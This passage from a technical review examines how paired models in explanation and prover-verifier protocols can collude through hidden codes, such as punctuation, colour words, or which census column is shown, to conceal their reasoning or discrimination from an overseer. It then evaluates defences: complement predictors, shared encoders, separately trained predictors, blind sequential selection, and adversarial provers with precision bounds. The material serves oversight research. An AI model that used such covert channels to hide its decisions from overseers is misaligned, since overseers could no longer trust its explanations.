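| Shared reward and code | 0.590 (0.411 to 0.748) | 6 of 10 |
| Code plus stated intention, when the two agree | 0.480 (0.317 to 0.640) | 9 of 10 |
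| Code plus stated intention, when they conflict | 0.525 (0.298 to 0.737) | the same ten markets |

The test separated the markets with a code from those without one, but the monitor flagged the coded markets least often. When it read only the first seller's messages, it answered "no" in all 50 markets. That was partly inevitable, since the script produced the same mix of neutral messages whether or not they carried a code. The nine alarms in markets without collusion are also weaker evidence against the monitor than they seem, because the other sellers were openly discussing price floors, which a stricter overseer might have wanted flagged.

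An outsider that ignored every message would also show no change, so the test has to establish that the outsider took the messages into account. The evidence for this is weak, because even when the first seller stated its intention openly, the outsider's response to the meaning was only 0.052, with an interval from 0.003 to 0.104.

The code was also about as easy to find as a code can be, because Denamganaï told the pair to use it and it lay in a feature that paraphrasing nearly always destroys. A code carried by the choice of what to say would survive the paraphrase and not affect the result. The test is therefore unsuitable for most explanation protocols, where the code lies in which word or pixel the selector shows. The outsider is a copy of the partner, so the test could also miss a convention that both have in their weights. Finally, the test detects only private channels, so it would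 miss collusion that needs no messages, such as two sellers keeping prices high because they share a reward.

### Swapping the partner

An older check replaces the partner. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained agents in separate runs to play a cooperative game. They compared how each agent scored when paired with its own partner (self-play) and with agents from other runs (cross-play). Agents trained by one existing method did well with their own partners but failed with every other agent trained by that method. The difference between the average self-play and cross-play scores shows how much the agents depend on arbitrary conventions.

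The same swap would expose the scrambled coordinates described earlier, which a soundness test cannot detect. A verifier from another run would look in the wrong part of the image, so its accuracy would fall.

Jethani and colleagues replaced the predictor with an evaluator, EVAL-X, which learns to classify inputs from randomly chosen features and so never trains on the selector's choices. The selector that showed one pixel of each digit reached 96.0% accuracy with its own predictor but only 11.4% with EVAL-X, barely better than guessing among ten digits. Accuracy for INVASE, another method that trains both models together, fell from 93.1% to 50.3%. When Jethani and colleagues instead trained a selector with a predictor that had learned from random features, accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 86.7%. Some loss is therefore normal, so a small drop does not prove that the models are using a code.

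The replacement must not be trained on the messages under test. ROAR, an earlier procedure, trains a new predictor on the selected features, and Jethani and colleagues point out that this predictor can learn the code too.

A replacement can also be too similar to the agent it replaces. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) questions the usual practice of swapping agents between runs of the same program, since details of the program may lead every run to the same convention. It proposes swapping agents between different implementations of a training method instead. But partners that differ too much can fail for innocent reasons. *Learning Multi-Agent Communication with Contrastive Learning* (2023) predicts severe drops in performance whenever agents have trained only with their own partners. A drop shows that the replacement doesn't share a convention, but the convention could be harmless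 shorthand.

A selector can also learn to score well with the replacement evaluator. Hsia and colleagues showed that two simple schemes for encoding the label earn the best possible scores from EVAL-X, the evaluator designed to catch such encoding. For example, a selector could classify a review first and then show whichever word the evaluator most strongly associates with that class. The evaluator would give the right answer, but the selector would still have done the classifying out of sight.

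### Explanations that give away the answer

Written explanations raise a related problem, because an explanation can help a reader predict a model's answer just by stating it. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, try to separate this from real help. They train a second model, the simulator, to predict the first model's answer from the input, the explanation or both. An explanation "leaks" if the simulator can predict the answer from the explanation alone. They measure how much adding the explanation to the input improves the simulator's predictions, separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations. The LAS score is the unweighted average of the two results.

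Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak the answer. The simulator predicts 80 of those 90 answers from the input alone and all 90 with the explanation, a gain of 11.1 points. The other ten explanations mislead the simulator, which predicts seven answers from the input alone but only four with the explanation, a loss of 30 points. Overall accuracy with explanations is 94%, but LAS, which weights the two groups equally, is (11.1 − 30)/2 = −9.4.

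Hase and colleagues found this pattern on a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With one model's explanations, the simulator was 93.72% accurate, but LAS was −15.83. With explanations written by people, accuracy was 98.36% and LAS was 4.31. About 97% of the human explanations for this task leaked too, so leaking is not a fault in itself. But because LAS weights leaking and nonleaking explanations equally as groups, the remaining 3% determine half of the score.

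LAS does not distinguish a hidden signal from a plain statement of the answer, because it counts both as leaks. A private code would even raise the score within the leaking group whenever the simulator could not guess the answer from the input alone. The simulator could learn such a code because it trains on the model's own explanations.

Comparing the simulator with human readers can help detect a hidden signal. Three of the researchers did the simulator's task on 600 cases and agreed with it about leakage in 468. In 87 cases, the person saw a leak that the simulator missed. In the other 45, the simulator recovered the answer from the explanation alone and the person did not. A hidden signal would produce cases like these, but so would human error, and the researchers got only about 70% of the underlying questions right.

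Asking people to rate explanations is no substitute for testing whether a hidden signal is being used. In a separate survey, the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation leaked the answer.

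## Does limiting the number of words or features stop collusion?

The usual safeguard in explanation protocols is a cap on how much the selector may show. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, introduced the design that most later work on text builds on. The selector gives each word of a review a tag *z*ₜ, which is 1 if the predictor may see the word and 0 if not. From the words tagged 1, the predictor estimates the rating *y* that the reviewer gave, on a scale from 0 to 1. If its estimate is *ŷ*, the cost for that review is:

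(*ŷ* − *y*)² + λ₁ Σ *z*ₜ + λ₂ Σ |*z*ₜ − *z*ₜ₋₁|

The first term is the prediction error. The second grows with the number of words shown, and the third grows each time the tags switch between 0 and 1, so one phrase adds a smaller penalty than the same words scattered. Training samples a few selections for each review and makes those with a lower total more likely, without any labels for which words are good reasons.

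The formula ignores what the words mean, so a code that uses few words gets a small penalty. Lei and colleagues set λ₂ to twice λ₁, with λ₁ around 0.0003. The penalty is then 20λ₁ + 4λ₂, or 0.0084, for showing 20 words in two separate phrases, and λ₁ + 2λ₂, or 0.0015, for showing one word. A pair that used a single word as a code for the rating would reduce its penalty by 0.0069 per review. This is a large reduction, since a predictor that read the full reviews had an average squared error of only 0.0087.

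Even so, the selector scored well. It showed 14% of the words in each beer review to explain the appearance rating, and 96.3% of those words came from sentences that people had marked as being about appearance. The figure was 95.1% for smell and 80.2% for palate. But this only tests whether the words come from the right sentence, so a pair of models that used "amber" to mean a high rating and "yellow" to mean a low one would still get a perfect score.

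### The colour words

Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019) saw something very similar in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* when they trained the same kind of model to classify reviews as positive or negative. They kept only the sentences about appearance and penalised any rationale that had more than three pieces or more than 20% of the words. The selector mostly chose colour words. From a positive review of a dark beer with a huge tan head that left thick lacing on the glass, it chose "dark-brown/black color". Most of these reviews begin with the colour, so the selector nearly always had a colour word to show. Yu and colleagues concluded that the pair had assigned some colours to positive reviews and others to negative ones.

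Accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 82.3% for a model that read all the words. A version with the repair described below reached 80.4% and chose "huge tan" and "thick lacing" for the same review.

The evidence for a code is suggestive but not conclusive. Yu and colleagues inferred it from the chosen words and the lost accuracy, and did not test the selections on an independent predictor. Some colours may also be real evidence, since "washed out yellow" sounds like criticism. Lost accuracy is an odd sign of collusion, because a selector that classified reviews as well as the full-text model and passed on its answer would have scored about 82%, with no loss. If the selector and predictor did use a code, it fitted the training reviews better than new ones, and a better code would have been harder to notice.

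The same model may have avoided this problem in 2016 because it predicted numerical ratings. Yu and colleagues suggest that ratings give the selector more detailed feedback than yes-or-no labels do, which makes codes less likely to form.

### Why a tighter cap can make things worse

A prover limited to three pieces and 20% of the words can still send far more than the two different messages it needs to encode a verdict. Tightening the limit hurts honest selections before it stops such a code, because the real evidence may take eight words while a code needs only one.

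The usual way of choosing a cap tends to favor settings where the selector encodes the answer in its choice of features. Jethani and colleagues compared L2X, which has a hard limit on the number of features, with INVASE, which penalizes each feature selected. For each method, they kept the setting that showed the fewest pixels while staying within 5% of the accuracy of a model that saw the whole image. This rule is sensible if the selector doesn't encode the answer. For L2X, they tried limits from 1 to 200 pixels, and the rule led them to a limit of 1, at which the pixel's position gave away the digit.

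A selection can also carry hidden information even when every feature in it is real evidence. In one test by Jethani and colleagues, each case has 11 numbers. If the eleventh is negative, the label depends on the first two numbers. Otherwise, it depends on the third to sixth. The selector can read the eleventh number, show only the group that matters, and leave the eleventh out. The predictor then infers the rule from the group it receives. Jethani and colleagues proved that this is the pair's best strategy when there is a penalty for each feature selected.

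The explanation then omits a number that mattered in every case. In three tests, L2X and INVASE included the deciding number between 24% and 62% of the time. The theory predicts 0%, but training was incomplete and L2X was sometimes allowed to select more numbers than it needed. Doctors might meet the same problem with troponin, a blood marker of heart damage. If an abnormal troponin result means that a heart scan best predicts a patient's survival, and a normal one means that a chest X-ray does, the explanation could show the scan and never mention troponin.

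### Selection creates its own correlations

A predictor can learn to trust full stops even when they have nothing to do with the label in the data, as Liu, Niu and colleagues explain. Suppose 1,000 reviews all contain full stops and half are positive, so a review with a full stop has a 50% chance of being positive. An untrained selector might happen to show a full stop as the rationale for 300 positive reviews and 200 negative ones. Now 60% of the reviews with a full stop as the rationale are positive, and the predictor learns this pattern because it trains on the rationales.

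Their experiment with random selections, described earlier, showed that a predictor readily learns such accidental patterns. Earlier research on spurious correlations mostly looked for them in the dataset, but removing all of those would not remove this kind.

### Checking what the selector left out

Yu and colleagues left the message space alone and added a third network, the complement predictor, which tries to guess the label from the words the selector did not show. The selector pays a penalty of

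max(*L*ₚ − *L*_c + *h*, 0)

where *L*ₚ is the predictor's loss, *L*_c is the complement predictor's loss, and *h* is a margin set in advance. Suppose the selector shows only a comma or a full stop. The predictor's loss is zero, but all the words of praise and complaint are still in the remainder, so the complement predictor's loss is close to zero too and the selector pays nearly the whole of *h*. If the selector instead shows all the evidence, the complement predictor can only guess. With two equally common classes its loss is then one bit, and the penalty disappears for any margin up to one bit.

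They tested this with an ordinary selector and with one that first classifies the whole review, then uses its verdict to help choose words. The second selector could easily pass on that verdict through a code. The rationales averaged eight words, and a model that read the full text scored 87.1%.

| Selector | Accuracy from the rationale | Accuracy from the remainder |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.4% | 74.6% |
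| Ordinary, with complement control | 82.9% | 73.2% |
| Given its own verdict | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| Given its own verdict, with complement control | 85.3% | 73.6% |

The third row shows a working code. Eight words were enough to match the full text, yet removing them barely reduced accuracy, so they can't have held much of the evidence. Complement control reduced accuracy by 1.7 points and lowered the remainder's score from 85.8% to 73.6%, still far above the roughly 50% that guessing would give. Two people who read reviews with the rationales blanked out guessed the sentiment correctly 58.0% of the time with complement control and 63.5% with the ordinary method.

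The repair also has a theoretical gap. Yu and colleagues proved that a selection is optimal if it is short, it is enough to predict the label, and the words left out are not. A selector could meet all three conditions by showing every word of praise or complaint and adding a comma or a full stop as a signal. The predictor could then read the punctuation and ignore the rest. The overseer would see the real evidence, which is much better than seeing only a comma, but would not know whether the predictor had used it.

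### Sharing an encoder

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *FR*, argue that the problem arises because the predictor learns faster than the selector, so it settles on whatever an untrained selector happens to show. When they varied the two learning rates in the standard design, the rationales were best with the predictor's learning rate at about a fifth of the selector's.

Their own method, Folded Rationalization, makes the selector and the predictor share an encoder, the part of a network that turns words into numbers. Each model adds only a small final layer. Because the encoder has to read whole reviews to find the useful words, it should learn to treat a comma and a full stop alike, and then the predictor cannot assign them different labels. Liu, Wang and colleagues proved this only for a model that has fitted the data perfectly, and only for words that carry no information about the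 label in any context. Colour words probably carry a little, so the proof probably doesn't apply to them.

The most useful evidence comes from a test in which researchers planted a code. Before joint training, they taught the selector to show the first word of a review for one class and hide it for the other. They stopped this early training at several levels of accuracy, then trained the pair as usual on reviews of palate. The table gives F1, which combines the share of selected words that people had also marked with the share of marked words that the selector found. Predictive accuracy is in brackets.

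| Accuracy of the planted code | Standard design | Shared encoder |
|---|---|---|
| No code planted | 65.5 (90.0%) | 67.0 (89.7%) |
| 62–63% | 43.9 (87.2%) | 59.6 (84.0%) |
| 66–67% | 42.7 (83.9%) | 63.4 (81.5%) |
| 71% | 10.8 (84.1%) | 58.1 (88.3%) |
| 76% | 8.8 (87.6%) | 51.0 (84.8%) |

In the last row, the standard pair had almost stopped showing the words people considered relevant, yet its accuracy was only 2.4 points lower than without a code. Ordinary training apparently improved the code instead of removing it, since the pair started with a signal that was right 76% of the time and ended up right 87.6% of the time. The shared encoder did much better, although its F1 also fell by 16 points.

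It is unclear how well this carries over to stronger models. When Liu, Niu and colleagues ran Folded Rationalization on reviews of appearance with about 10% of the words shown, F1 was 50.8 with a small recurrent network and 26.4 with BERT, a larger pretrained language model. The better language model did not produce better rationales, but this doesn't establish that the BERT pair colluded, because large encoders may be harder to train in this setup for other reasons. Adding a repair based on an adversarial selector raised the scores to 57.7 and 33.6.

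### Training the predictor separately

In REAL-X, Jethani and colleagues trained the predictor only on random selections, as they did with the evaluator EVAL-X. The selector can still send a code, but the predictor has no chance to learn it.

EVAL-X uses a single predictor for every possible selection, which might make it a poor judge. To check, the researchers took the tests with 11 numbers and trained a separate model for each of the 2,048 possible selections. EVAL-X's scores were slightly lower than those of the separate models, but it ranked the methods in nearly the same order. The researchers also built a control, BASE-X, which uses REAL-X's optimiser but trains the selector and predictor together. On handwritten digits, BASE-X's accuracy fell from 92.8% with its own predictor to 56.9% with EVAL-X. REAL-X's accuracy fell by only about seven points, so joint training accounted for most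 of the difference.

The pattern was similar on chest X-rays, where the task was to recognise an enlarged heart and guessing would score about 50%. L2X scored 75.0% with its own predictor but 54.0% with EVAL-X. Two radiologists then ranked the four methods on 50 X-rays by whether the selected regions were enough for a diagnosis. REAL-X's average rank was 1.08, and the others' ranged from 2.29 to 3.57. For an overseer, this ranking matters more than the accuracy figures because it tests whether a person can use the message.

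REAL-X also selected the deciding number every time in the tests with 11 numbers, but it selected some irrelevant ones too. In one of those tests, irrelevant features made up 10.7% of its selections, compared with 1.3% for INVASE.

### Choosing without seeing the rest

The selector can still do the classifying when the predictor is separate, as it does in the schemes that earn top scores from EVAL-X. Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024) argue in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* that a separate predictor helps but doesn't fix the underlying problem, which is that the selector has access to the whole input before it chooses.

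Their example has two independent features, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the label is their sum. An honest pair would need both features to be sure of the answer. Their selector follows this table instead:

| First feature | Second feature | What the selector shows | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | First feature = 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | Second feature = 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | Second feature = 0 | 1 |
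| 0 | 0 | Nothing | 0 |

Each message occurs in exactly one row, so the predictor can always determine the sum and both features, even though the selector hides 62.5% of the values. Every value the selector shows is true and relevant. A reader who didn't know the rule would give the right sum an average probability of only 44%. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* describes the same symptom, in which explanations predict better than the values in them should allow.

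Oosterhuis and colleagues proved that a selector avoids such leaks if and only if the probability of each selection depends only on the values it shows. The selector in the table breaks this rule. When the first feature is 1, the selector shows it if the second is 1 and hides it if the second is 0, so the choice reveals the second feature.

Their method, sequential unmasking without reversion, satisfies the rule by making the selector pick the first feature before it has access to any values, so its options are the same for every input. The selector then receives that feature's value and either stops or reveals more, but it can never take a feature back. Hidden values cannot influence its choices because it has no access to them. In the example, the selector would have to reveal both features to determine the sum with certainty.

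This closes the channel, but it makes the selector much less useful. On a long review, a selector that has read everything can go straight to the sentence about appearance, while a blind one has to start at some position and search. The guarantee also fails if the selector sees the rest of the input, for example because an overseer lets it read the whole review to save time.

### What a cap guarantees

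A cap ensures that the predictor never reads the hidden values directly, whatever the models have learned. But as with the punctuation code, those values can still affect the verdict through the selector. Suppose a lender wants to keep an applicant's nationality out of its decisions and hides that column from the predictor. If the selector can read the column, it can show income first for one nationality and expenses first for another, and the predictor can learn to infer nationality from the column it sees first. The lender would have to remove nationality from the selector's input too, along with anything that reveals it. Or it could choose one list of columns in advance and use it for every applicant. The choice of columns would then reveal nothing about any applicant, but the explanation could no longer adapt to the case.

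## Does a feature limit work once an adversary is added?

Blinding the selector makes it much less useful. Another approach lets the selector read everything but discourages private codes by adding a second prover, which is rewarded when the verifier gets the answer wrong. If the first prover and the verifier use the punctuation code, the second prover can show a full stop from a negative review, and the verifier will call the review positive. The verifier keeps losing reward this way until it stops trusting punctuation.

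This attack works because nearly every review contains both marks. It mostly fails against real evidence, because the second prover may show only words from the review, and few negative reviews contain "superb".

### A rival selector for each class

Chang and colleagues built this game for text, with two selectors and a verifier for each class. For the class "negative", one selector reads only negative reviews and the other reads only positive ones. Each picks a few words to pass as evidence of a negative review. The verifier receives one selection and estimates the probability that it came from a negative review. Both selectors are rewarded for a high estimate, while the verifier is rewarded for telling their selections apart. Three other players do the same for "positive".

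The rival does best by showing each word as often as the first selector does, or as close to that as its own reviews allow. Suppose every review contains a full stop, while "refund" occurs in 40% of negative reviews and 5% of positive ones. If the first selector shows full stops, the rival can match it exactly and the verifier can only guess. If the first selector shows "refund" whenever possible, the rival can do so in only 5% of its reviews. If the two classes are equally common, a selected "refund" then comes from a negative review 40 times out of 45, or 89% of the time. The first selector therefore does best with words that are much more common in its own class.

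The proof assumes that words occur independently within each class, which is not true of real text. It also assumes perfect players, so it doesn't measure how informative the words are when training produces imperfect ones.

Chang and colleagues also changed the length penalty to pull the share of words shown towards a target instead of towards zero, so showing only a full stop is penalised as too short. With about 10% of words shown, the F1 score against human markings of beer reviews was 59.9 for appearance (56.2 for the standard design) and 50.9 for palate (47.5), but only 40.1 for aroma (57.3). A possible reason is that the passages people marked for aroma often mix praise and complaint, while each selector picks text that supports only one side. As with the earlier methods, agreement with human markings is only indirect evidence about codes.

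### Three players and a "don't know"

*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) turned the idea into a guarantee that researchers can calculate from test scores. Its system has one verifier, Arthur, and two provers that handle all the classes. The helpful prover, Merlin, tries to get Arthur to name the right class, and the adversary, Morgana, tries to get Arthur to name a wrong one. Both provers read the whole input *x* and choose a mask *s*, which marks at most *k* pixels or columns to show. A fixed or random value replaces the rest. Arthur has no information about which prover sent the message, and may answer "don't know" instead of naming a class.

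Let *A*_c be the probability that the verifier gives to the true class and *A*₀ the probability that it gives to "don't know". The two losses are:

helpful prover's message: *L*₁ = −log *A*_c

adversary's message: *L*₂ = −log(*A*₀ + *A*_c)

The helpful prover minimises *L*₁ and the adversary maximises *L*₂. The verifier minimises (1 − γ)*L*₁ + γ*L*₂, where γ sets the weight on soundness. These losses penalise the verifier for answering "don't know" to a message from the helpful prover, but not to one from the adversary.

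The researchers set γ above 0.5 to favour soundness, which leaves the helpful prover little to gain from the punctuation code. Under this code, the helpful prover shows the verifier full stops from positive reviews, and the adversary shows it full stops from negative ones. If the verifier responds to a full stop by giving probability *p* to "positive", its loss on these messages is proportional to −(1 − γ) log *p* − γ log(1 − *p*), which is lowest at *p* = 1 − γ. With γ at 0.67, "positive" gets a probability of only 0.33. The rest goes to "don't know", because any weight on "negative" would give the adversary a reason to show full stops from positive reviews too.

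The same pressure acts on a selector that shows real praise and adds a comma as a signal, because an adversary could easily fool a verifier that read only the comma. The complement predictor could not prevent this kind of signaling.

It also matters that the verifier judges each message alone. Hammond and Adam-Day describe the protocol as closely related to debate, but a debate judge sees both sides' messages together. Wäldchen and colleagues give an example in which seeing both messages lets a code survive. Each item is a pair of numbers, and each number occurs once in each class, so one number alone is no evidence of the class. For instance, (1, 2) and (3, 4) are in class A, while (3, 2) and (5, 4) are in class B. The helpful prover always shows the smaller number. The verifier considers every item that fits the numbers shown and picks the one with the largest sum.

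For the item (3, 4), the helpful prover shows 3. The items containing a 3 are (3, 4) and (3, 2), so the verifier correctly picks (3, 4). No number the adversary can add will change that choice. If the verifier receives only the adversary's message, a 4, it follows the same rule and picks (5, 4), which is in the wrong class.

### What the test scores guarantee

In this system, completeness and soundness are measured on test data. The completeness error ε_c is the share of cases in which the verifier fails to name the right class from the helpful prover's message. The soundness error ε_s is the share in which the adversary gets the verifier to name a wrong class. Both are calculated separately for each class, and the higher value is used. "Don't know" counts as an error for completeness but not for soundness.

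The guarantee concerns the precision of a selection, which is the share of all cases containing the selected features that belong to the same class as the original case. If all reviews contain a full stop and half are positive, a full stop has a precision of 0.5. This holds even if the helpful prover shows full stops only from positive reviews, because precision excludes any information conveyed by the prover's choice of features. Researchers can rarely measure precision directly, since a feature large enough to identify a class is unlikely to occur twice in a complex dataset.

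For two classes, Wäldchen and colleagues proved that the average precision of the helpful prover's selections is at least

1 − ε_c − (κ/α)ε_s / (1 − ε_c + (κ/α)ε_s/B)

B is the class imbalance, the size of the larger class divided by that of the smaller. The relative success rate α compares the two provers only on cases that contain a feature with which the helpful prover has convinced the verifier of some class. It is the adversary's success rate at arguing for that class when it is wrong, divided by the helpful prover's success rate when it is right, for whichever class gives the lower ratio. The asymmetric feature correlation κ measures how well the helpful prover and verifier can do with features that are individually uninformative.

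The table uses a completeness error of 0.05 and a soundness error of 0.01, with α and B equal to 1. The last column gives how much information the features must carry about the class on average, out of a possible 1 bit.

| κ | Guaranteed precision | Guaranteed information in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.03 |
| 784 | 0.06 | none |

The same excellent test scores can thus support a strong guarantee or none, depending on κ. One advantage of the theorem over the equilibrium result of Anil and colleagues is that it does not require training to have converged. Researchers can stop training at any point, measure the two errors and apply the formula.

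### Fish and fruit

Wäldchen and colleagues explain κ with a strange set of 14 images. Class A has six images that each show a different kind of fish, and one image of six fruits. Class B has six images that each show a different kind of fruit, and one image of all six fish. The helpful prover shows a fish for class A and a fruit for class B, and the verifier answers A when it sees a fish and B when it sees a fruit.

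This fails only for the two images with six objects. The image of six fruits belongs to class A but has no fish for the prover to show, and the adversary can show one of its fruits to suggest class B. The image of six fish has the reverse problem. Completeness and soundness are therefore both 6/7. Yet each individual fish appears in one image of each class, so its precision is only 0.5.

κ measures this lopsidedness. Among the class B images that contain any fish, a given fish appears in all of them, since there is only one. Among the class A images that contain any fish, it appears in one out of six. The ratio is 1 ÷ 1/6 = 6. In general, κ is an average of such ratios, for whichever class and set of features makes it largest.

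With 99 kinds of fish and fruit instead of six, completeness and soundness rise to 99% while precision stays at 0.5. An overseer who assumed that κ was 1 would calculate a guaranteed precision of 0.98.

The message "there is a fish" is decent evidence for class A, since six of the seven images with fish belong to that class. But it helps only because people can see what the fish have in common. If the message instead referred to an arbitrary list of pixel patterns, the verifier and the overseer would both need the list to read it.

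### Why the message space matters again

κ can never exceed the number of different features that a single case contains. That number is also the number of messages available to the prover for that case. Feature limits did little against one-bit codes on their own, but once there is an adversary, they also limit how large a hidden correlation the pair can exploit.

The upper bound on κ depends heavily on the type of feature. If the provers must show a cutout of fixed size and shape, there are about as many possible cutouts as pixels, so κ is at most about *d*, the number of pixels. If they may show any subset of pixels, the bound is 2ᵈ. For a 28-by-28 image, these bounds are about 784 and 10²³⁶. Wäldchen and colleagues constructed a dataset in which κ itself grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

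Even 784 is too many for the worst-case guarantee to be practical. With a completeness error of 0.05, guaranteeing a precision of 0.9 would require the adversary to succeed in at most about one case in 15,700. κ also multiplies the sampling error from a finite test set. With 9,826 test cases, the researchers' sampling formula adds about 0.015 to both the completeness error and the adversary's success rate at 95% confidence. If κ were 50, a perfect score on such a test would guarantee a precision of only about 0.55.

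A small message space also helps because the adversary can try every message. An adversary that checks all 3,432 ways to show seven of 14 columns never misses a feature that would fool the verifier, so α is at least 1. Checking every selection of six pixels out of 784 is impractical because there are 3.2 × 10¹⁴ of them.

### Hiding sex in a census table

Wäldchen and colleagues used records from the UCI Census Income dataset to test whether an adversary can expose a colluding prover and verifier. They removed the columns for marital status and relationship, which are closely tied to sex. They then trained the verifier to accept only men and let the provers show just one column. In some runs, they also penalized the helpful prover for showing the "sex" column.

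| Soundness requirement | Penalty for showing sex | What the helpful prover showed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Sex | Successful, open discrimination |
| None | 3.5 | Education for men, working hours for women | Successful, hidden discrimination |
| At least 90% | 3.5 | Sex | Successful, open discrimination |
| At least 90% | 10 | Other columns | Accuracy of 0.45 |

The second row shows the same kind of code as the comma and full stop. Every record has entries for education and working hours, so the prover could signal the applicant's sex by sending education for men and working hours for women. An overseer would think the decisions depended on education and hours. The code stopped working once an adversary was added, because the adversary could show the verifier a man's working hours or a woman's education. The prover and verifier then had to reveal the sex column or stop discriminating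 effectively.

The accuracy of 0.45 is not strictly comparable with a coin toss, because the verifier could also answer "don't know". Despite this low accuracy, the other columns do contain information about sex, since an ordinary network given all of them together predicted it with 75% accuracy.

Standard explanation methods, which score how much each column contributed to a network's answer, did much worse on the same task. For each of six methods, the researchers trained a network to discriminate by sex while keeping the sex column's score low. Each network was about 98% accurate, and none of the explanations highlighted sex.

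The result is good evidence that an adversary breaks this particular code, but the worst-case theorem does not guarantee it. The table had 11 columns left, so κ could be as high as 11. With 90% soundness and perfect completeness, the guaranteed precision would be 0.91 if κ were 1 but only 0.48 if κ were 11, which is no better than guessing.

### Large masks and small masks

Wäldchen and colleagues compared the guarantee with measured precision on two pairs of handwritten digits, 2 against 4 and 6 against 9. They estimated precision by finding other images that contained the same selected pixels. The guarantee was close to the measured value when the provers could show many pixels but fell sharply when they could show only a few.

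The researchers' explanation is that when the verifier has little information, it tends to fail on one of the digits while still recognising the other. Suppose it names every 6 correctly but only 40% of the 9s. The worse class determines the completeness error, so the error is 0.6 and the formula cannot guarantee a precision above 0.4, even if the pixels shown are excellent evidence. The researchers suggest training the verifier to keep completeness equal across classes.

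The guarantee was also too pessimistic when the helpful prover was a trained network and the adversary was an optimiser. The network had to learn from training images what to show, while the optimiser could search each test image directly.

The guarantee never exceeded the measured precision, which the researchers take as evidence that κ and α were harmless here. The check is less demanding for large masks, because fewer images match a mask as it grows, until the only match is the image it came from, which always has the right class. In the two illustrated examples, only 13 and 16 images contained the selected pixels.

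In another test, with five digits, they estimated how much information came from the choice of pixels rather than their content. They took how uncertain someone would be about the digit if they knew only that the image contained those pixels, then subtracted an upper limit on the verifier's uncertainty. For example, if the pixels leave 1.5 bits of uncertainty but the verifier is wrong only 5% of the time, the verifier's uncertainty is at most about 0.4 bits, so at least 1.1 bits came from the choice. Without an adversary, the estimate was large for small masks. Adding an adversary reduced it to zero, and the verifier made more errors.

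If a few pixels aren't enough to identify the digit, a prover and verifier without a shared code will often get it wrong, and the overseer has to allow a larger message to reduce those errors.

### How strong must the adversary be?

κ and α appear in the formula only as the ratio κ/α, so an adversary 50 times less successful than the helpful prover weakens the guarantee as much as a κ of 50 does.

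Wäldchen and colleagues show how this could happen. Suppose images in class A have exactly *k* non-zero pixels, whose values add to a fixed total. Images in class B have many non-zero pixels, including a set of *k* with the same total. For class A, the helpful prover shows all the non-zero pixels. For class B, it shows any *k* + 1 of them. The verifier checks the count and the total, and is always right. The pixels it accepts for class A also occur in class B, so they are uninformative. To exploit this, however, the adversary would have to find the *k* pixels with the right total, a version of the subset sum problem, which is NP-hard.

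The researchers expect real data to be less of a problem than this, provided that the adversary's algorithm is at least as powerful as the helpful prover's. That condition matters for one use they propose, in which a regulator would require a hiring classifier to have high completeness and soundness, and an auditor would test it with their own adversary. If the company's selector is much more capable than the auditor's adversary, a high soundness score proves little. Test data usually can't be used to measure α, because that requires cases from the wrong class that contain the helpful prover's features, and for large features there may be none.

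κ is also hard to estimate, but it may be hard to exploit too. The pair would need a set of features that are uninformative individually but crowded into a few cases of the wrong class, like the fish. Wäldchen (2023), in *Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection*, proved that finding the most deceptive set is NP-hard. The problem resembles searching a social network for the group of a given size with the most friendships. Under a further conjecture, no efficient algorithm can always get within a factor of about m^(1/8) of the most deceptive set, where m is the number of possible features.

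Ignoring constants, that factor is only about 2.3 for 784 features and 65 for 3.2 × 10¹⁴. In the worst case, the true shortfall in precision can be around m times the shortfall implied by the test scores, so the proof still allows a lot of deception. It also concerns the hardest datasets, not typical ones. Wäldchen points out that classification itself is NP-hard in the worst case, yet neural networks manage it on real data. A more practical obstacle is that the pair must learn its code from training data and still be able to use it on new cases.

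### The same game with language models

*Bounding Hallucinations* (Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues, 2025) used the game to train language models that answer questions from a supplied text. Each prover hides 60% of the text. The helpful prover keeps the parts that support the right answer, and the adversary keeps the parts most likely to mislead the model. The model can answer or reject the question.

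On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one passage, three small models had a soundness of 24–28% after ordinary fine-tuning and 90–92% after training with the two provers. Completeness fell from 98–99% to 90–94%. These figures cover only questions that the model answers correctly from the full text. The gain did not appear on TriviaQA, where ordinary fine-tuning already gave a soundness of 91–95% and training with the provers gave 85–93%.

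Deiseroth and colleagues also calculate how much information the text must have contributed to the answer, but they assume that κ and α are both about 1. They argue that a dataset with a large κ would be malformed and that researchers could filter out the cases that make it large. That is a lot to assume when the provers may hide any combination of sentences, since there are about 63 billion ways to hide 24 sentences in a 40-sentence text. With completeness and soundness at 90%, their guarantee is 0.28 bits out of a possible 1. If κ were 5, it would be about 0.005 bits.

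*Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) applies the same game to concepts instead of pixels or words.

### What an adversary leaves in place

An adversary removes correlations that the prover's selection creates, but not those already in the data. When Wäldchen and colleagues put the relationship and marital status columns back into the census table, the helpful prover could avoid the sex column under the heavier penalty and still reach 71% accuracy, mostly by showing the relationship column. The adversary could not stop this, because a woman's record rarely says "husband". Anyone can see what that entry implies, so it isn't a private code, but a rule that banned only the sex column would not prevent its use.

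Similarly, if every boat in a dataset is on water and no other image contains water, a patch of water predicts a boat with perfect precision there. The overseer would at least see that the verdict was based on water, and could then look for the gap in the data.

The adversary also earns its reward only for wrong verdicts, so it doesn't counter signals about other subjects. Suppose five sentences in a review each prove that it is positive. The helpful prover can show any of them without weakening the verifier's soundness, and its choice can carry 2.3 bits about the reviewer. The verifier has a reason to learn what the choice encodes only if its reward also depends on knowing about the reviewer.

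## Does a fixed vocabulary of concepts close the channel?

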